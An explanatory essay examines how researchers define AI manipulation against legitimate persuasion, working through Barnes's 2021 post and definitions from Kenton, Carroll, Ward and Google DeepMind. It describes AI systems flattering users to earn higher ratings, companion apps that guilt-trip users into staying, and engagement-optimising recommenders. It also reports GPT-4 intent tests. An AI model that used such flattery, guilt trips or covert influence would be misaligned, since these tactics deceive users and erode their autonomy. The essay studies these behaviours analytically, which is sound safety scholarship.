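# Telling legitimate persuasion from manipulation by AI systems: the definitional problem in Beth Barnes's "Risks from AI persuasion"

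## What Barnes's post asks for and leaves undefined

Conversational AI systems can change what people think and do. A chatbot that explains a tax rule does this, and so does a companion app that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. Most people would welcome the explanation and object to the guilt trip. Researchers who study the risks of AI usually call the objectionable kind "manipulation", and they would like to measure it, train models not to do it, or have governments restrict it. All of these require a way to tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and researchers have not agreed on one.

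Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is an early and detailed treatment of the risk. The long post appeared late that year on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers publish and argue. Barnes was then at OpenAI. She left in 2022 and now runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced AI models can do. Her METR staff page, *Beth Barnes*, also lists earlier work at DeepMind.

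Barnes argues that machine learning is well suited to persuasion, because persuasion is profitable, needs only short conversations and yields plenty of feedback to train on. She doubts that existing persuasion techniques work very well, but suspects that the bottleneck is personal attention, which AI companions and assistants could supply without limit. In the worst case, ideologies would spread and hold their followers far more reliably than they do now, leaving societies split into isolated camps or stuck under stable authoritarian rule. She guesses that this threat is perhaps a tenth as large as the standard AI alignment risk, that powerful systems will pursue goals their developers never intended.

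Five terms recur in this literature:

- **Persuasion** is any communication that changes what a person believes or does. It is the broad term and includes manipulation.
- **Rational persuasion** works through reasons and evidence that the person can weigh.
- **Manipulation** is the illegitimate part of persuasion. Where it begins is the open question.
- **Deception** causes someone to hold a false or misleading belief. Accounts differ on whether the deceiver must intend it.
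- **Coercion** gets someone to act by leaving them only one acceptable option.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, also use "persuasion" broadly and cite Barnes as one precedent. They exclude coercion because a person can in principle resist persuasion. They define manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and treat deception as one form of it. That definition is already a substantive position, and they concede that in many cases there may be no clear line. Their example is an advocate who selects only the facts that help the case, which may mislead even though each fact is true and can be checked.

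### Two interventions that need a test

Barnes lists four points at which someone could step in:

1. Keep highly persuasive systems rare, by not building anything too good at persuasion and by limiting the time people spend with AI.
2. Learn to tell systems that manipulate from systems that usefully inform, then ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them.
3. Build machine learning tools that recognise manipulative content at scale, so that individuals can filter what they read and watch.
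4. Give people other defences, such as critical thinking techniques or a way to verify that they are talking to a human.

Barnes is most hopeful about detecting manipulative systems and filtering manipulative content. Restraint seems hard to her because everyone is so excited about building powerful AI, and she doubts that critical thinking and similar defences would scale. She also thinks people need to adopt trustworthy filters before very persuasive systems become common, because after that whoever controls those systems could take over any scheme for certifying honest AI.

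Restraint and human verification work without a definition of manipulation, an advantage Barnes does not mention. A developer can cap the hours a user spends with a companion, and a CAPTCHA only has to separate humans from machines. Detection and filtering do need a definition. A regulator who bans manipulative systems has to state what the ban covers, and an engineer who trains a filter needs thousands of examples already labeled manipulative or informative. Barnes does not tell either of them how to distinguish the two. She writes "manipulative vs usefully informative" as though the difference were obvious, which it is in crude cases.

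The subtle cases are harder, partly because a ban applies to whole systems, while a filter checks individual messages. An assistant might summarise the news accurately but pass over most stories that embarrass one political party. A filter that checked each summary separately would pass them all. To object to the assistant, a regulator would need a standard for the pattern of omissions, or for whatever produced it, rather than for single messages.

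Barnes's advice to AI companies also doesn't settle how to tell legitimate persuasion from manipulation. She suggests that they forbid customers to use their models for "any kind of persuasion or manipulation". Read literally, with persuasion in its broad sense, this rules out using a model to write a charity's appeal for donations or a student's practice debate speech. A company could enforce such a rule without drawing the distinction, because the rule bans both.

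### Benchmarks for success, not legitimacy

The most exact passages in the post set three benchmarks for persuasive ability, but they don't define manipulation. For "highly competent persuasion", a person talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie and show them realistic fake videos. The avatar succeeds if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for the next few days. A "companion bot" succeeds if, after some months, the person has an emotional bond with it and it sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The operator can choose which opinions it promotes. An "assistant bot" earns trust by being right about things the user can check. The user then relies on it for questions they can't check and lets it filter their news.

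Barnes estimated that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the avatar had a 15% chance of becoming feasible well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and each of the bots had a 30% chance. She called these numbers "very made-up".

All three benchmarks measure trust or changed opinions. An honest assistant with an excellent record could also meet the assistant benchmark, and its users would be right to rely on it. Similarly, in Barnes's optimistic scenario, after ten years most people prefer AI systems that independent bodies have certified as truthful, and use browser extensions to screen out content from uncertified ones. These people have handed a great deal of judgement to machines, and she counts this as a good outcome. Barnes offers the benchmarks as measures of capability, and a high score cannot show whether a system manipulated anyone.

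### Why persuading is cheaper to train than explaining

The definition matters for training as well as for policing. Developers commonly refine language models with human feedback. People called labellers rate a model's replies or pick the better of two, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The model learns to produce whatever earns good ratings, which may not be what the developers intended.

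Barnes points out that this method favours persuasion over explanation. To train a system to persuade, a developer can ask labellers whether it persuaded them, but to train a system to explain correctly, the developer needs experts in the subject to check each explanation. She calculates that at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 5 million hours of labellers' time. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each ending with a report of what the labeller now thinks. She gives no matching figure for experts, but if an expert charged $200 an hour and needed an hour per explanation, the same money would buy 500,000 checks, one for every sixty persuasion conversations.

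Barnes acknowledges that the cheap signal has faults. It records what people say they believe minutes after a conversation, but they may believe something else, or return to their earlier view within a week. Follow-up surveys would help but cost more. The signal may also get even cheaper. Jones and Bergen cite work by Khan and colleagues in which language models' ratings of persuasiveness agreed fairly well with people's, so a developer could replace many of the paid labellers with another model.

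A rating for persuasiveness also fails to separate good methods from bad ones. Good arguments often persuade, so a system in training will use them where they work and something else where they don't, and the labeller will report being convinced in both cases. This can happen even if nobody wants a manipulative product. In the scenario Barnes calls central, companies use ordinary user feedback to improve their assistants. On contentious topics, users reward compelling arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the opposing case, so the assistants learn to supply both.

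In that scenario, governments also require AI systems to explain themselves, but the rules don't define a correct explanation well enough, so developers train their systems to output reasons that sound plausible. If a ban on manipulation were defined as poorly, developers could likewise train their systems to avoid only the kinds that inspectors recognise.

### Truth and fair means

Barnes uses two criteria in the post without separating them. One is whether the person ends up believing something true, and the other is whether the system changed the person's mind by fair means.

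Most of her recommendations are based on the truth criterion. She wants developers to align models to truthfulness and accuracy rather than to any particular set of values, to measure truthfulness, and eventually to certify it. She also wants labellers to have better guidance on deciding what is true.

Barnes proposes a browser extension or augmented-reality tool that would edit text and video to convey the same ideas without the powerful charisma and rhetoric, or with less attractive actors. The tool is meant to keep the means of persuasion fair by removing influence that the content doesn't justify. It would not filter out false claims. The proposal comes closer than anything else in the post to a working test of manipulation, which is to remove the delivery and see whether the message still convinces. The test would be partial at best. It would miss an advocate who picks only the helpful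 facts, and it would sometimes remove real information in a speaker's manner, such as an honest witness's hesitation.

Barnes uses both criteria when she discusses fact-checking. In her pessimistic scenario, technology companies under public pressure use machine learning to attach "context" to misleading posts, and they adjust the wording to combat disinformation more effectively. Barnes observes that this ends up very similar to optimising for persuasion, with experts and authorities choosing the target beliefs. If the experts are right, readers end up with truer beliefs and the system does well by the truth criterion, yet she still treats this outcome as pessimistic. She also criticises the fact-checking she had seen by 2021 on both grounds. It offered little argument beyond appeals to experts, which is a fault of method, and it sometimes got things wrong. Her example is the removal of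 posts that proposed a laboratory origin for COVID-19.

The criteria can conflict in either direction. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that smoking is dangerous by inventing a friend who died of lung cancer at 41. The user ends up with a true belief, but through a trick. Now suppose a doctor in 1975 told a patient that stress and excess acid had caused his ulcer, and explained the evidence available at the time. The doctor argued honestly but left the patient with a belief that was probably false, since researchers later traced most such ulcers to a bacterium or to common painkillers.

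A truth-based filter could catch the chatbot by checking each sentence rather than the conclusion, because the dead friend is invented. But the chatbot could instead wait until the evening after a family funeral and show the user real photographs of diseased lungs. Every statement would pass a fact-check, and many people would still think it had exploited the user's grief. Barnes reports that Replika, a companion app, used guilt-tripping to keep customers talking, and a guilt trip need not contain any factual claim. So a truth standard alone would miss some of the conduct she objects to, while a standard of fair means would allow honest errors. Which standard a regulator should enforce depends on which harm the rule is meant to prevent, and Barnes worries about both.

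### Who decides what is true

Barnes writes that even in the best case it will be hard to ensure truthfulness "without locking in our existing biases and assumptions", although truth looks like the easier criterion to apply because developers can at least build tests with answer keys. Whoever writes the answer key works from the beliefs of their own time and circle. If developers in 1975 had trained an assistant on the mistaken medical consensus about ulcers, it would have repeated the error to millions of patients and might have marked down the researchers who challenged it.

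In Barnes's optimistic scenario, certified systems are suitably uncertain and tend to report what different groups say instead of answering directly. This lowers the risk of enforcing a mistake, but someone still has to choose which groups to mention. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has since proposed a standard based instead on what the person would endorse once informed.

Barnes described the gap between training for persuasion and training for correct explanation as a matter of cost, since the latter relies on expensive experts. A commenter under the post replied that in philosophy, asking labellers whether an argument persuaded them is as easy as in any other field, but there is little idea of what would make an explanation correct. Spending more on experts does not close that gap, because they have no agreed test to apply. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom Forethought's *Could AI help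 solve philosophy* introduces as a long-standing contributor to AI safety and decision theory, takes a similar view. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how to recognize a right answer to one.

This problem matters in practice because Barnes's worst outcomes concern religions and political ideologies. Disputes over these involve many checkable facts, but they also depend on what people owe one another and how they ought to live, and the opposing sides share no standard for settling those questions. A filter or regulator would therefore have to judge much of what an AI preacher or campaigner did by its methods, and would first need an account of which methods are fair.

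## Definitions by how the influence works on a person's reasoning

Philosophers have mostly tried to distinguish manipulation from other influence by what it does to the target's thinking. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, last revised March 2026), opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has already tried giving her reasons, and he won't use force. He could still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Noggle lists ten such tactics. People could reasonably call any of them manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

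Most accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason, that it is a kind of trickery, or that it is a kind of pressure.

### Bypassing reason

The bypassing account fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message that flashes past too quickly to notice makes someone buy a Coke without deliberating. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly works much less well. But if "bypass" means skipping deliberation altogether, the account leaves out all of Irving's tactics. Tonya still deliberates while he nags her, though perhaps badly.

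One repair is to define manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum do this, and by hidden they mean that people aren't conscious of the influence and couldn't easily become conscious of it. This covers misdirection, gaslighting and framing effects. Patients seem to agree to surgery more readily, for instance, when they hear that 90% of people survive it than when they hear that 10% die. But the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. If a companion app sends sad messages whenever a user says goodbye, the user can see that it is pushing them to stay. Some philosophers answer that manipulators hide their intentions even when they don't hide the influence, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

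Michael Klenk drops the secrecy requirement and argues that manipulation is always careless, meaning that the manipulator picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason for the target to do what the manipulator wants. Nagging a parent to buy a phone fits this account, because it can work whether or not the parent has a good reason to buy one. The account also fits Barnes's worry about training a system on labellers' reports that it convinced them, since this training rewards whatever method worked. But carelessness is a state of mind, and it isn't clear that a language model has states of mind. The careless party might be the developer who chose the training signal.

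Another repair is to count every non-rational influence as bypassing reason, whether or not the person notices it. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this covers too much, including influences that aren't obviously manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give a smoker no new information. Someone who asks "how would you like it if she did that to you?" is often appealing to feelings more than facts. Someone who dresses up for a job interview wants to make an impression that one good outfit can't justify.

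A defender could reply that emotions are part of reasoning, so some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion. That seems right, but we would still need to know which ones, and that is close to the question the idea of bypassing was supposed to answer.

Several recent accounts avoid the word "bypass". Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator uses a person's capacity for reasoning to undermine their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Noggle worries that there are several notions of a reason. If a chatbot shames a user into giving a month's salary to famine relief, the user may be responding better to moral reasons and worse to prudential ones. Renzo needs to specify which kind matters before anyone can apply his account.

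### Trickery and pressure

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception, defining manipulation as getting someone to adopt a faulty mental state. This could be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something irrelevant. Iago, the standard example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, along with unwarranted suspicion and jealousy. Guilt trips also fit when the guilt is excessive. The account does worse with charm, nagging and emotional blackmail. If Irving truthfully tells Tonya that he will sulk unless she does what he wants, she has made no mistake about her situation.

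Its supporters also disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or must be one that the influencer regards as faulty. A doctor in 1975 might have sincerely told a patient that stress had caused his ulcer. On a strict reading, the first version makes the doctor a manipulator because he passed on a false belief. The second does not, but applying it to a language model would require finding out what the model regards as false.

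Pressure accounts cover the blackmail and nagging cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug, but takes it because his physician has made clear that refusal will upset her. He could refuse, so she hasn't coerced him, but she hasn't persuaded him with reasons either. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. Pure misdirection is a counterexample, since a con artist can fool someone without pressuring them. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

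Since trickery and pressure each cover cases that the other misses, a definition can join them with "or", as Joel Rudinow's did in 1978. Noggle is reluctant to settle for this, because it doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things. Others doubt that any explanation exists. Shlomo Cohen, for example, argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another in overlapping ways and that the category has no sharp boundary. Engineers can work without a unifying explanation, and the best-known definition from AI research also joins the two with "or".

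### Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) is a DeepMind paper from the same year as Barnes's post. It covers accidents rather than deliberate misuse. In these accidents, developers wrongly specify what a system should do, and it learns to deceive or manipulate people although nobody wanted that.

Their definition of deception comes from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's work on animal signals. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

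1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

A bird might give its flock's hawk alarm when there is no hawk. The other birds flee, which would be the right response if there were one, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require the bird to intend anything or to have beliefs about what the others believe. They want to be able to identify deception by an AI system without having to establish what it intends, which is difficult.

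They make one change, letting Y include the withholding of a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left this out because silence seems deceptive mainly between those who are supposed to cooperate, and animals that are fighting or choosing mates often aren't. An AI system, however, is supposed to cooperate with its user. With the change, the definition counts the news assistant's silence as deceptive when it skips most stories that embarrass one party, if readers take the silence to mean that nothing happened and then rate the assistant more highly.

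White lies also count as deception, because the definition applies whether the receiver gains or loses. Kenton and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should know whether an AI system's statements are true, and that a system can usually help someone without lying to them.

This definition separates deception from error by whether the signaller benefits, where many other accounts use intent. For an AI system, benefit can mean a lower loss or a higher reward, the numbers that training is meant to improve. A chatbot that gets a train time wrong and gains nothing by it has made an error, but one that tells users their weak business plans are excellent has deceived them if flattered users give better ratings. The two call for different remedies. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never remove them all, but developers control the reward and can stop rewarding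 flattery.

### Their definition of manipulation

The definition of manipulation has the same structure. A language agent's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, as a result of any of these causes:

- **Bypassed deliberation.** The influence bypassed the human's rational deliberation. This is the bypassing account.
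- **A faulty mental state.** The human adopted one, as in the trickery account. Some versions of that account add that the faulty state must typically be against the person's interests, but Kenton and colleagues don't.
- **Pressure.** The human faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says. This is the pressure account.

They again leave out intent and require a benefit to the agent, so that the definition covers manipulation that the system's objective encourages. One advantage of this approach is that a developer can inspect a reward function, whereas nobody can yet reliably inspect a model's intentions. Micah Carroll and colleagues have since restored intent as a feature of manipulation, alongside covertness.

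The wording doesn't quite fit the examples that Kenton and colleagues adapt from an earlier edition of Noggle's article. One is peer pressure, where the agent suggests that a user's friends would disapprove of a choice. The pressure clause covers only a cost "from the agent", but here the cost comes from the friends. If the friends really would disapprove, the user hasn't adopted a false belief either, so the example counts as manipulation only if it bypasses deliberation. Kenton and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what bypassing deliberation means. The pressure clause also sets no upper limit on the cost, so a system that threatened to publish someone's medical records would satisfy it, though most philosophers would call that coercion.

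### Smoking pictures and sad stories

The pictures of smoking's harms are a good test because they seem benign but fit the definition. Suppose a developer trains a quit-smoking chatbot and rewards it whenever a user reports a day without cigarettes. The chatbot shows a user a photograph of a diseased lung. The user is disgusted and stops smoking, and the reward goes up. If the user quit because of the disgust and learned nothing new, the photograph arguably bypassed deliberation, so the chatbot manipulated the user.

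Suppose a general assistant, whose reward has nothing to do with smoking, shows the same person the same photograph and gets the same result. Under this definition the assistant did not manipulate anyone, because it gained nothing. That makes sense for a developer trying to find out what the reward encourages, but much less sense to the smoker, who had the same experience both times. The definition also treats the quit-smoking chatbot's photograph the same on an ordinary afternoon as on the evening after a family funeral, when many people would find it far more objectionable.

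Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition also covers harmless entertainment, such as a story that plays on emotions or a joke that depends on a brief false belief. They suggest that some of these cases might not count if the agent makes clear that it is providing entertainment. This disclosure should help when the problem is a false belief, since a reader who knows that a story is fiction won't believe it happened. It helps less when the emotion carries over into real decisions. For example, a moving story about a refugee family could change how a reader votes, even if it is clearly labelled as fiction.

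They defend the breadth as a security precaution. They would rather know about every such behaviour, including those that benefit the person, and decide afterwards whether to act. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. This is a reasonable trade-off for a developer auditing a model before release, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's attention.

False alarms would do more harm in a filter of the kind Barnes wants, because the filter acts on what it flags. Suppose that one in fifty emotionally charged messages in a person's feed is objectionable. A filter that flagged all fifty would raise 49 false alarms for each message it correctly flagged, and would hide charity appeals and health warnings along with guilt trips. Most people would turn it off. A second stage could pick out the objectionable messages, but it would need the definition that Barnes left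 out.

The filter also lacks most of the information the definition depends on. It has to judge a message before the person responds, usually without information about how the developer trained the system that wrote it. If a political campaign instructs a model to frighten voters, the voters' response benefits the campaign but may have no effect on the reward used to train the model. Kenton and colleagues' paper didn't cover this kind of misuse, but a filter would have to handle it.

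A related problem arises in training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could use human ratings to penalise manipulative language, but a person the system has manipulated may rate that language highly. They propose that someone outside the conversation do the rating. This protects the rater from the influence, but the rater still has to decide whether a sad charity appeal counts as manipulation.

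### Google DeepMind's current definition

Google DeepMind's more recent work uses a narrower definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 framework, in which manipulation differs from other persuasion by deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. In the 2026 version, a manipulator influences someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny.

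This definition doesn't require that the agent benefit, so it would classify the two smoking chatbots the same way. It also has no separate clause for pressure, so it's unclear whether it covers an open threat to sulk, which misrepresents nothing and only debatably exploits a bias. The word "deliberately" restores the intent requirement that Kenton and colleagues had removed. Researchers can supply the intent in an experiment, as they did here by giving the model a covert goal in its instructions. A regulator who finds a guilt trip in an ordinary chat log may have no such instructions to use as evidence of intent.

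Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. Manipulation always does "process harm", even if it doesn't work, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate. It does "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does, to their detriment. An evaluator can therefore object to a failed attempt, which isn't possible under Kenton and colleagues' definition because it requires a response. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

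It is still unclear what the definition means by circumventing someone's capacity to reason. Misrepresenting information is fairly easy to recognise, but exploiting a mental shortcut isn't. An assistant explaining an operation has to mention either survival or death first, and the order may affect the patient's choice. Noggle argues persuasively in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an influence can be manipulative even if some influence is unavoidable. A passenger on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door. So it matters why the assistant chose one framing over the other. If training favoured "90% survival" because patients rated it as more reassuring, it is hard to say whether anything exploited them deliberately.

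### Developers' written rules

AI companies also publish rules for how their own models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment does not define these terms. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

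The revision puts more weight on human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and help them reflect where appropriate. For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

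This is useful guidance about whose decision it is, and it comes close to a test of what the person would endorse once informed. It is less helpful about which methods of persuasion are legitimate. The model could say that the recipient will probably forward the email to the whole department, or that only a childish person would send it. Both might make the user stop and think, but only the second looks like manipulation, and the passage doesn't explain why.

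Gaps like this matter because these documents can affect training directly. Anthropic says its equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, plays a crucial role in training its Claude models. A model trained on a rule with an undefined term will still learn some way to apply the term, and the developer may not know which.

Cass Sunstein and Anne Barnhill think progress is possible without settling the general definition. Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that the law needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms worth regulating. Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature of an influence that people object to, then asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. An engineer could follow her advice by asking labellers whether a companion app said it would be hurt if the user left. Labellers could answer this more consistently than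 whether the app bypassed the user's reason. The engineer would have to keep adding questions, though, because a system that learns from what persuades people may find tactics the existing questions don't cover.

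## Definitions by the system's incentives, intent and covertness

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask how an AI system could come to manipulate people without its designers intending it, and how anyone would recognise it. They describe two main ways this could happen. A language model that learns to imitate internet text will also learn the manipulation in it. A system that developers optimise for approval, clicks or viewing time may learn to manipulate people because this raises its score. For example, a recommender might steer users into a very long video series that they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that unintended manipulation may be a much greater risk than people deliberately using AI to manipulate.

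Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The first two concern the system more than the person it influences.

### Incentives

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' requirement that the agent benefit, but they thought a developer could work out the benefit from the objective function. Carroll and colleagues think the developer has to look at the whole training setup, including the data. For example, a model can learn guilt trips from internet text even though its training objective is only to predict the next word.

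The usual tool for working out incentives is the causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely. A diagram has a decision node for what the system chooses, a utility node for what training maximises, and structure nodes for anything else that matters. An arrow means one thing directly affects another.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is any good, then rates the answer out of five. The reply is the decision, the rating is the utility, and the user's belief about the plan comes between them:

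reply → belief → rating

Suppose also that a flattering reply convinces users that their plan is strong, while a candid one convinces them that it is weak. Users who think their plan is strong give a 5 and the others give a 3, so the chatbot's best policy is to flatter. Everitt and colleagues use a counterfactual to test whether the belief earns the reward. In it, the reply is still flattering, but the user has the belief that the candid reply would have produced. The rating falls from 5 to 3, which means that the chatbot gains by controlling the belief and so has an instrumental control incentive.

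Carroll and colleagues say that such an incentive exists whenever a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the thing it influences. But the path means only that an incentive is possible, because the diagram shows what may affect what, not how much. If users gave a 5 regardless of what they believed, there would be no incentive.

Diagrams like this are good for checking proposed fixes. Kenton and colleagues suggested having someone outside the conversation do the rating. This removes the arrow from the user's belief to the rating but creates a new path through the outsider's belief.

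The diagram doesn't distinguish flattery from teaching. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that sets maths exercises, which is useful only if it changes what students believe. If its reward is the students' test scores, the path runs from exercise to belief to score, which is the same structure as the flatterer's. A developer could remove the incentive by penalising any influence on beliefs, or hide it by optimising the system against a deliberately false causal model in which exercises don't affect beliefs, but either change would make the system useless as a tutor.

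An incentive to manipulate isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It may have had too little data or training, or have settled on another strategy that works fairly well. The incentive may also be weak if the system has little power over people, or if it only optimises one step ahead, since a recommender can't addict someone with a single video.

An incentive is also not necessary for manipulation. In principle, an untrained system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. A more realistic case is a chatbot trained with a reward model, a second model that developers often use to predict what people would prefer. According to *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reward models respond to surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. A confident tone can then raise a reply's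 predicted rating without affecting any user's beliefs. A chatbot that becomes overconfident through this training could still, as a side effect, make millions of users more certain than they should be.

### Intent

Carroll and colleagues add intent to their definition to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. They say a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about machine minds and that it doesn't excuse the designers. That caution seems right, since *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. Kenton and colleagues had avoided the question by leaving intent out of their definition.

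Two earlier accounts offer conditions that someone could try to check:

- **Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner** say, roughly, that a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative.
- **Hal Ashton**, drawing on criminal law, says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

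Suppose a companion app tells a user who is logging off that it will be lonely. It could have said goodnight instead, and it can observe whether the user keeps typing, so half of Ashton's conditions are easy to check. Foresight is much harder to check, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in billions of numbers, and nobody can look up what it expects a sentence to do. Its goals are just as hard to determine, because it may not be pursuing the reward it received in training. Researchers hope that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, will eventually help.

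*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that doesn't require access to the system's internals. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

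Ward and colleagues' definition of intention fixes a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A recommender that maximises viewing time does best when a user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but is outside the recommender's control. On the older definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when they are asleep, whereas on Ward and colleagues' definition it intends only the viewing it can influence. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, the same path that makes an instrumental control incentive possible.

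However, intent alone doesn't separate good influence from bad. In the same example, the recommender can get the maximum score either by matching the user's taste for comedy or drama or by showing addictive videos. Both policies aim to get the user to watch. The objection to the second is about its means, so we still need an account of which means are fair. The definition also excludes side effects, even ones the agent knows about. If a recommender made its users miserable while increasing viewing time, and their misery didn't contribute to the increase, the misery wouldn't count as intended.

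Ward and colleagues test for intent from the outside by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes its behaviour. They tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. They also told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

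A third test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused to translate them when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, this shows that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may have inferred from the extra sentence what the text was about, or that the sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

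The same problem would arise with the companion app. An evaluator could have the user promise to stay for another hour whatever the app says, and see whether the guilt trip disappears. If it did, the app might have been trying to keep the user there. But the guilt trip might also disappear if the app were only imitating how people talk at goodbyes, because a user who promises to stay isn't saying goodbye. Telling these two explanations apart would take many variations on the conversation, and the GPT-4 tests were only demonstrations on single exchanges.

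Researchers still disagree about how much a formal definition settles. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what counts as an agent's intention is negotiable even with a working definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same research group's test to the design, asking whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. That should be easier to establish from a developer's records, but it would miss the cases Carroll and colleagues care most about, where the manipulation was not part of the design.

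Definitions of deception are split in a similar way. *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers as *The Reasons that Agents Act*, requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, bases its definition on animal signalling, as Kenton and colleagues did.

### Covertness

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues see it as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, by which they mean influence that the person generally knows about. Someone who doesn't know about an influence can't consent to it and may fail to resist it. An early draft of their paper made covertness a requirement for manipulation, on the grounds that influence a person knows about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they reject it but are influenced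 anyway.

The last step seems too quick. A user may resent a companion app's guilt trip and still give in, but the app hasn't coerced them, because logging off was an acceptable option. With guilt trips in mind, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but not the whole test. Tarsney rejects covertness as a requirement.

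It is also unclear what the person has to be unaware of. Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, in which the person may be unaware of the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effect on their decisions and values. The companion app's user knows about the attempt, but probably doesn't know that training favoured this wording because it kept earlier users online. If ignorance of how the influence works is enough, the guilt trip is covert after all, but so is the maths tutor, since few students know why they got a particular exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people don't understand them.

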